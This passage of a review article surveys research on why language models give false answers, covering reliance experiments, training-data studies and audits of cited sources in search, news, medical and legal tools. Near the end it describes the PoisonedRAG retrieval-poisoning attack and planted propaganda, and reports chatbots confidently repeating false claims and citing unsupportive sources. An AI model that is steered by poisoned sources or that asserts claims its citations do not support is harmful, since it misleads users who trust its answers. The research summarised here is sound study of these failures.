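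Linked sources make answers easier to check because the reader doesn't have to search for evidence. They also let the reader catch errors that the model makes with full confidence. But the reader still has to open the page, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. People who skip those steps may treat the link itself as a sign of quality, which is harmful when the answer is false.

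A quoted excerpt removes most of the steps in checking a citation. In one of Warren and colleagues' designs, tapping a citation opens a panel with passages from the cited page, so the reader can compare the claim with the source without leaving the chat. Earlier research they review suggests that people engage more with evidence in a drop-down panel than with links to other sites. However, an excerpt can leave out the sentence that qualifies it.

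An interface can also display disagreement between answers. If a model gives three different birthdays for the chemist when asked three times, the system could show all three instead of picking one. Even a reader who knows nothing about the chemist can then see that at least two must be wrong. Like semantic entropy, this method fails when the model repeats the same mistake every time.

### An experiment with explanations, sources and contradictions

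The best early support for this view comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer at first, but then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and got the right answer.

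The main experiment tested such effects on 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. The questions came from a set of 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right on half of each person's questions, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

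The first two columns of figures show how often people's final answer agreed with Theta's. The last gives the share of all answers they handled appropriately, calculated from the other two.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
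| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. About two-thirds of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an answer with an explanation, whether or not Theta was right.

Sources were more useful, reducing agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raising agreement with right ones by six. The six-point rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. Even so, people with sources handled only 52.6% of the answers appropriately, barely better than chance. The figures are low partly because of the choice of questions, for which people tended to find the wrong answers more plausible.

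The links seem to have helped mainly when people opened them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no links. People took about two minutes per question when they opened links, instead of one, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference. The conditions also favored the links, which led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong.

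Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so some of the gap may come from the three questions involved.

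### Better decisions, not less trust

An experiment in which every answer is false can't show whether a design helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Liao and Sundar also gave some users of their health assistant a warning icon, and others a button to check the information. The icon alone made no difference, while people who clicked the button trusted the assistant less. Lower trust was an improvement here because every answer the participants received was false, but a button that made people suspicious of everything would have produced the same result.

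A design succeeds if it increases the share of answers that people handle appropriately, which depends on how accurate the system is. Theta was right only half the time, which favors designs that make people reject answers. If people had accepted right answers and wrong answers as often as they did with Theta, but the system had been right 90% of the time, they would have handled 69% of answers appropriately with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Adding explanations to sources helps once the system is right more than about 57% of the time, if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one. At 90%, sources alone are better only if accepting a wrong answer does nearly seven times as much harm.

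The kind of explanation matters too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. The AI got four of the eight wrong, and people earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the published scores. A reasoning trace is the text some models write before their final answer.

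| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full trace judged just as many answers correctly, so the figures support only the narrower claim that the two-sided arguments were the one addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. That makes them the better choice where such mistakes would do serious harm. However, each group had only 25 people, and the advantage over showing nothing was about 13 judgments out of 200. Chance could easily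 produce a difference of that size, so settling the question will require experiments closer in scale to the one Warren and colleagues ran on 5,151 people.

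## Whether training data explains and predicts false answers

Interfaces and checkers deal with false answers after a model has written them. If training data explained most of those answers, developers could prevent many by choosing the data more carefully and predict where others would occur.

### Searching the corpus for errors

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, made one of the broadest attempts to trace errors to training text. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, from writing programs to summarizing news, and checked about 150,000 answers automatically. The scores are now out of date, since the best model was GPT-4, but the study's searches for the errors in large collections of web text are still useful.

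They sorted errors by whether the text contained the correct fact, a false statement (or a true one that becomes false out of context), or neither. An error can fit both of the first two categories. For example, the web has both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya.

Software packages gave the clearest sign of copying. Programmers reuse code by importing a package by name, and code written by models sometimes imports packages that Python's public package index doesn't list. The table shows how many of these apparently invented names appeared in a corpus.

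| Model | Corpus searched | Names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Only OLMo's developers had published its training data, so the other rows use public corpora as stand-ins. OLMo also has the lowest share.

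A match can come from a document with nothing false in it. When Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five names per model, they found private files from someone's own project, functions inside other packages, retired packages and code in other programming languages. Some packages had a different name in the index. For example, programmers correctly type "rest_framework", which the study counted as a hallucination, to use a package indexed as "djangorestframework". The study also lacks a baseline, and names like "container" and "my_class" would turn up in almost any large corpus, whether or not a model had learned them there.

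Questions about US senators show the opposite pattern. The researchers asked whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, using only combinations for which the answer was no. One model named John Breckinridge when asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania. For the Llama models, the corpus commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the named senator's true education, so adding an accurate page would not have helped.

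False pages probably didn't cause models to invent meetings between historical figures either, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. For 100 sampled errors of this kind from each of three models, the names of the two people in each error rarely appeared in the same training document. Of 100 errors examined in news summaries, 83 came from misreading the article in the prompt.

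Deleting false pages would therefore have prevented few of the errors in these case studies. A provenance record could still help with the package names, because a developer who knows that a name comes from a private project or a retired version can label it or filter it out.

### Predicting errors from word counts

The amount of training text on a subject might predict errors even if no single page explains them. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They also retrained a model without some of those documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell. This is good evidence that coverage affects accuracy on average, but a user needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

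Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested how much simple counts from the training data help detect hallucinations. They indexed the 1.3-trillion-token RedPajama corpus with a suffix array, the structure OLMoTrace uses, and questioned two models trained on the corpus. For each question, they counted how often every run of one to five tokens occurred in the corpus. For example, a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto contains the common run "for the Communist" and the rarer "21, 1848".

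They measured prediction by AUROC, the same pairwise comparison of right and wrong answers on which semantic entropy scored 0.79 (79%). Chance gives 0.5. The frequency of the words in the question scored only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where models answer from memory. On CoQA, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, word frequency had no measurable relation to accuracy. The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted accuracy better than any of the counts.

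Combining the answer's probability with the counts helped a little. On TriviaQA, the best classifier using only probability told right answers from wrong ones 77.6% of the time, and adding counts raised this to 78.2%. On NQ-Open the figure rose from 64% to 75%, but results there varied widely between random splits of the data, and when the researchers used a different formula to turn the counts into scores, no classifier beat the original 64%. Some of the improvement may also come from detecting formatting failures rather than factual errors. One classifier they inspected had isolated a group of 57 wrong answers, and the printed examples from that group consist only of "Q:".

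Like OLMoTrace's matches, exact counts miss reworded text. In the corpus, 44% of the five-token sequences from NQ-Open questions never occur, though many are ordinary English. A model that answers such a question correctly must have learned from differently worded text.

A subject's popularity doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that follow a familiar association from those that don't, and reports that with Llama 3 8B, the first kind occurs mainly on popular subjects, as right answers do.

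Labeling answers "rarely mentioned in the training data" in an interface would thus be a poor way to indicate confidence. The label would raise doubts about many correct answers and give no warning when a model mixes up two famous people. The probability a model assigns to its own answer is a better starting point, and using it requires no access to the corpus.

### Changing how often facts appear

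Counting words is a crude way to measure exposure to a fact. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead controlled exactly how often each fact appeared, to test an earlier form of the singleton bound. (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved that bound, were the paper's reviewers.)

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which choose each word using only the one before it. Every training example was a true film record with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They drew the number of copies of each record from a Pareto distribution, so a few records were very common and most were rare. They could set the singleton rate by changing the shape of this distribution, without adding false records.

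Hallucination rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all of them were. This slope of one half is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. The result supports the predicted relation, but it doesn't show how much hallucination to expect from other models at a given singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably with the type of model and data.

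The researchers then held the singleton rate fixed and gave extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 film records in a training set, about 6%. This halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration. The model became overconfident about the word sequences in those records and wrote them more often, leaving less probability for doubtful combinations. Giving every record the same extra weight has no effect, because all the probabilities stay the same.

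The method worked less reliably on neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small networks on fictional biographies. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. For two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition cut hallucination by only 8% to 10%, and only when it came early. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four networks.

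These percentages also describe text that the models generated without being asked a question. A model can lower its rate of false statements by writing more about people whose details it gets right most often, but this doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its error rate stayed roughly level after the late repetition but kept falling with ordinary training.

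The experiment confirms that a model can invent facts even when all its training text is true, as those who blame guessing argue. It also gives supporters of provenance a use for their records beyond finding false pages. Developers routinely remove duplicate text before training, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once. Miao and Kearns argue against removing duplicates everywhere. But repeating text also repeats its mistakes, so a developer would need provenance records to know which copies come from a reliable source.

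### Facts that a model has but cannot recall

The singleton bound concerns facts missing from the training text, but the models got the senators' education wrong even though the training text included it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that such failures of recall are now the main problem for the strongest models.

Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the missing name and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They then removed the article and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

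GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% without writing out reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Facts about little-read subjects were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than facts about popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. For these facts, more training text would probably help less than better ways of using what the model has already stored.

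The result may not apply to the obscure chemist. Developers are very likely to include Wikipedia in their training data, and other websites copy it, whereas her birthday may appear in only one local obituary. Calderon and colleagues also required a model to answer all four questions correctly more than half the time, which is a stricter test than the single question a user would ask.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different set of errors. They collected 111 answers in which one of three chat models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. Replacing that fact with the right one cut the share of answers with further errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing it with another wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, so the correction hadn't helped the models use knowledge they already had. When the researchers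 asked each question again on its own, the models got only two of the 111 right.

Sadi and colleagues infer that the models lacked the facts. But a single direct question can't show whether a fact is missing or inaccessible, and they did not give the models the kind of surrounding text that Calderon and colleagues used. They also chose obscure questions and tested weaker models. The main problem may well be missing knowledge in their tests and recall for frontier models on Wikipedia facts.

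The same paper tests whether a model's design matters when its training data stays the same by comparing Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained on one corpus. Pythia uses attention to draw directly on earlier tokens, while Mamba passes along a running summary of the text. The largest model in each family answered three of 200 obscure questions correctly. This is consistent with the data setting the limit, but with so few correct answers, the test could hardly have revealed a difference between the designs.

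The designs did differ when Sadi and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. At 1.4 billion weights, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 648 of 666 tests and Mamba in 186. At 2.8 billion, the counts were 650 and 566. Models trained on identical data can therefore have very different error rates. But the falsehoods came from the prompt, and the researchers left tests that vary the training data to future work.

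### When a common association wins

A model may fail to recall a fact because another fact appears more often in its training data and displaces it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports this tendency in OLMo, whose public corpus allows a direct comparison between the training data and the model's answers.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the effect in recent commercial models. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked the models which scientist was meant. One description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. They also asked the models about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

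In the table, the first figure is for a low reasoning setting and the second for a high one. DeepSeek's figures come from its ordinary and reasoning models.

| Model | Wrong, given only names | Wrong, given both profiles | Share of name-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 0.2% → 0% | 61% → 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 3.4% → 0% | 55% → 45% |
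| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.1% | 0% → 0% | 78% → 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 0% → 0% | 58% → 53% |

Many errors occurred even when the model answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's low error rate warrants some caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations between a scientist and a particular prize, post or field. A general preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one than on the rest. But they could not see the companies' training data, so they did not measure how often any association appeared in it.

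A follow-up experiment by Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), *When the Wrong Key Wins*, controlled frequency by using 50 invented pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They trained three small open models further on these people, varying how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. The greater the imbalance, the more that fact later biased the model towards the person it had usually appeared with. Measured in log-probabilities, the bias grew from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral 3, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 for Llama 3.2. The experiment shows that frequency can cause such a bias, but not how often the bias changes an answer, since Tong and colleagues report the shift in preference and not the number of new errors.

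A word's overall frequency seems to matter less. Common words get higher scores in a model's final calculation, whatever the question. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined open models with up to 14 billion weights and could often detect the first token of the right answer in the middle layers, even when the models wrote something else. Removing the advantage of common tokens rarely restored the right answer. Strengthening the right token directly restored that token in most failures for most of the models, but the full answers usually remained wrong.

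Hu and colleagues built their test, Scientist QA, to provoke confusion between similar people. On ordinary trivia questions from TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues attributed only 11% of errors to a distracting association. They classed 37% as missing knowledge and 48% as wrong knowledge, where the model gives a false answer even without a distraction. Their sorting rules differ between tests, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that competition between facts accounts for a minority of everyday factual errors.

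Errors of this kind undermine remedies that rely on the model's own uncertainty. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53 on Scientist QA, barely above chance, because the model often repeats the same wrong name. Better rewards for abstaining won't help much if the model has no sign that it should abstain. Comparing its answers with both scientists' full profiles raised the AUROC to 0.99. Retrieval can therefore help even with facts the model has already learned, provided that the system finds the right profiles. But supplying the text is not always enough, as the misread news articles in *HALoGEN* show.

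### An experiment that varies only the sources

None of these studies measures how much false answers would decrease if training data were better sourced. Kandpal and colleagues changed whether documents were present in the training data, and Miao and Kearns changed how often true facts appeared. The studies that planted falsehoods show that models can learn from false text, but they don't measure how many ordinary errors come from it.

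Researchers could test this directly by retraining one open model, such as OLMo, on corpora that differ only in how chosen facts appear. They could pick 4,000 obscure facts and assign them at random to four groups of 1,000. Facts in the first group would appear 20 times in accurate reference works, and those in the second 20 times in equally accurate forum posts. Facts in the third would appear 15 times correctly and five times with the same mistake, and those in the fourth would appear only once. The researchers would train a second model on the same facts with the groups swapped, so that a group of unusually easy facts could not distort the result.

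The test questions should use several wordings and allow the model to abstain. The researchers should also supply the original surrounding text, as Calderon and colleagues did, to separate facts the model never stored from those it can't recall. With 1,000 facts in each group, a rise in errors from 20% to 25% would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

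If the groups with 20 mentions had similar error rates and only the singletons did badly, developers would gain more from adding text to widen coverage than from vetting sources. If five false copies caused many errors, careful sourcing would matter much more than the *HALoGEN* case studies suggest. The researchers would need to repeat the test with a larger model, because the larger model in Jiao and colleagues' tests absorbed planted errors more readily.

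## Whether retrieval and citations remove errors or hide them

When Hu and colleagues gave models the full profiles of both scientists, the models almost stopped confusing the two. But the researchers had chosen the profiles. A search product has to find the right page itself, read it correctly and link to it, and the page has to be accurate.

### Four ways a sourced answer can fail

Suppose an airline accepts claims for its bereavement fare only before travel, and a customer asks its chatbot about the deadline.

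| What goes wrong | What the customer reads | What the linked page contains |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds another airline's policy | "You have 90 days" | The same 90 days |
| The search finds the right policy, but the model misreads it | "You have 90 days" | A rule that contradicts the answer |
| The link leads to a page about baggage | "You must claim before you travel" | Nothing about fares |
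| The airline's own page is out of date | "You have 90 days" | The same 90 days |

A customer who compares the answer with the linked page can catch the misreading and the baggage link, but not the outdated page, and can catch the other airline's policy only by noticing the name. The answer with the baggage link is true even though the linked page doesn't support it. The share of claims that their sources don't support can therefore be higher or lower than the share of false claims.

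The real Air Canada chatbot's answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel.

### One claim in nine

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, with links to sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

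By this measure, 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, including all 60 verdicts of "unsupported". But the researchers did not collect pages from social platforms, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. So 11% is probably too high for these searches, but half of them were about sports, and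 the rate could be quite different for other subjects.

### Why other audits found less support

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96% of them. After correcting for their classifier's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements they could check (95% interval 45% to 69%). For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements.

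Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building fact-checking models, ran a third audit for the *New York Times* using short factual questions from SimpleQA. The three audits used different standards for support.

| Audit | Questions | Text that had to support the claim | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 89% |
| Oumi | Short factual questions | The passages that Google's links highlight | 67% |
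| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 57% |

The subject of health alone doesn't explain the low figure in the last row. In the audit of trending searches, health had the highest support of any subject, at 95%, though this was based on only 74 overviews. The complexity of the questions also explains little of it. Before the correction, support in the health audit was 52% for the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex.

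The size of each unit probably matters more. The statements in the health audit averaged about 40 words, so many must have contained several claims. If 89% of single claims have support, and the claims are independent, a statement with four claims would be fully supported 63% of the time. The location of the evidence matters too. A fact in the third paragraph of a cited page counts as supported in the first row of the table, but not in the second if Google's link highlights a different paragraph.

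These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 89% is closest to what a reader would find by opening every link, and the 67% is closest to what a reader would find by reading only the highlighted passages.

### When accuracy and support diverge

Oumi tested the overviews before and after Google upgraded the model behind them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*. But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes", and its spokesperson argued that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and contains wrong answers in its key. Those complaints apply more to the 91% accuracy figure than to the change in how well the links supported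 the answers, since both rounds used the same questions.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that, in health answers, the share of an overview's statements that had support was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). GPT-4.1 scored the overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. The 320 overviews that cited nothing scored 40%, and those with sources scored 39%.

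This suggests that the model had other ways of reaching its answers. It doesn't prove that the sources were useless, because Google did not withhold them at random, and overviews without sources tended to answer longer and riskier questions. Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: the retrieved pages may be poor or out of date, the model may rely mainly on its weights, or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match. Testing these explanations would require running the same model with its search switched off.

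Checking whether sources support an answer also doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Some of the stated errors were serious. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, such as a two-week interval between blood tests for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for those questions, 22% contained at least one of the listed claims.

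### Memory against the supplied text

Brink and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether an answer came from a model's memory or from the prompt. To get clear examples of each, they first tested whether the model could recall a name from Wikipedia without the article. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to use its memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

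They then applied the classifier to a different set of questions. When the model already knew the answer but the prompt contained a randomly chosen passage, answers that drew on the passage had an error rate up to about 70% higher than those that drew on memory. This increase is relative, so an error rate of 20% would become 34%. When the model didn't know the answer but the passage contained it, answers that drew on memory had an error rate about 30% higher than those that drew on the passage.

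The 30% is surprisingly small, since the models had already failed these questions without the passage. Strict marking may partly explain this. The scoring rejected "smaller" when the expected answer was "smaller houses", so a model could read the passage correctly and still be marked wrong, which would narrow the gap.

The models usually ignored irrelevant text, and the classifier attributed 92% of the answers in that condition to memory. When both memory and the passage contained the answer, it attributed 87% to the passage. Designers of retrieval systems would want this, but it also means that a model will often follow a wrong page that looks relevant. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights. The classifier needs access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can't use it to find out which of Agnoli and colleagues' explanations is right for Google's model.

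### Answering with too little evidence

If the page a chatbot retrieves about bereavement fares omits the deadline, the chatbot should abstain or search again. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Hailey Joren and colleagues, mostly at Google, separated retrieved texts that contained enough information to answer a question from those that didn't. Google's small open model Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly when it had no retrieved text and 66% when the text was insufficient. The insufficient text seems to have made the model more likely to answer without giving it the facts it needed.

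Commercial products have also become less likely to decline to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false news claims in August 2025. They repeated the claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. By then the chatbots could answer questions about recent events by drawing on web search results, which included material published by propagandists.

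Google doesn't hold back its overviews when sources are missing, either. Agnoli and colleagues found that 18% of overviews on high-risk health questions cited no sources, compared with 6% on low-risk ones. Google could have omitted the uncited overviews and left the ordinary search results at the top of the page.

### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest test of news answers, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the others.

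One answer combined several of these failures. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

News stories that were still changing caused some of the most frequent problems, even though retrieval should be most useful for recent events. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Reports from different days can give different death tolls, each correct when published, so a system also has to work out which report is the latest.

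The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of its own answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU produced the newer set in May and June 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the percentages are out of date, but the EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. The raters worked for organizations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, which may have made them stricter.

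Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested only the task of identifying a source. It gave eight AI search engines excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the responses were wrong.

### Medical references and legal research

Current models rarely invent a medical paper when they can search the web, but they often give the wrong details for a real one. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers, while in 77% of them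 a valid PubMed number led to a different article.

Yesil Science describes this as citing real papers "for claims they never actually made", but a wrong number is a different fault, because the reference may still name a suitable paper. Software can detect a wrong number by comparing it with the title, but checking whether the paper supports the sentence requires reading the paper.

Shin and colleagues propose Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions about its own draft. On 270 references that experts had judged, it found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and passed 98.6% of the sound ones. At those rates, checking 1,000 of Claude's references and deleting those it flagged would lower the faulty share from 29% to about 1%, but would also delete around ten good references. This is far better than the claim checkers did in the cardiology and repair studies, probably because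 PubMed has a definite record for each paper. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a comparison of six medical research systems, reports that verifying and repairing citations raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9.

Legal research tools can hallucinate even when they search a good database. In a Stanford study released in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search large collections of cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Some of the cited cases were real but did not contain the rule the tool attributed to them, and others were no longer good law.

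General chatbots have since gained web search and narrowed the gap with specialist legal tools. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT with web search was about 80% accurate, as were three specialist tools. The specialist tools were still better at citing suitable authorities, which matters to a lawyer who has to defend each citation in court.

### When the source is false

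Checking that a cited page supports a claim doesn't show that the page is true, so the provenance of retrieved pages matters as much as that of training data. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the cited news and information sites from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the first page. But the top three results were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources, and many people read only those three. On health topics, Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD, and less on hospitals and government agencies, than the top five search results did.

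A site's reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. In the health audit, one measure of source quality had a weak positive correlation with the score for accuracy and completeness (0.10) and another had a weak negative one (−0.05). In the SimpleQA audit, Facebook was a source for 7% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, according to The Decoder.

Some publishers deliberately plant falsehoods. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, found that chatbots were using material from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). But a chatbot that cites such an outlet may be quoting a claim to rebut it.

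NPR and NewsGuard tested this more directly in the summer of 2026 with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Thirty questions are too few for precise rates, but the result suggests that how a system handles a false page matters at least as much as whether the search finds one.

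An attacker who knows the question can do much more damage. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five texts per question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Each text resembled the question closely enough for the search to select it, and also stated the false answer. This was a laboratory attack on a system without a strong filter, but a company could try something similar by publishing pages about its own products.

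Errors can also enter less deliberately, when a system cites a machine-written page that repeats another model's hallucination. In 2025, Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 10% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews as machine-written, for searches on subjects such as health, money and law. This figure does not measure how many sources were false, because the detector makes mistakes and a machine-written page can be accurate.

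AI-written encyclopedias make that repetition harder to notice. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. In a small test in January 2026, *The Guardian* found that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. If a Grokipedia article contains a made-up birthday for the chemist and ChatGPT cites it, the reader gets a link that matches the answer, even though neither model used a record of her birth.

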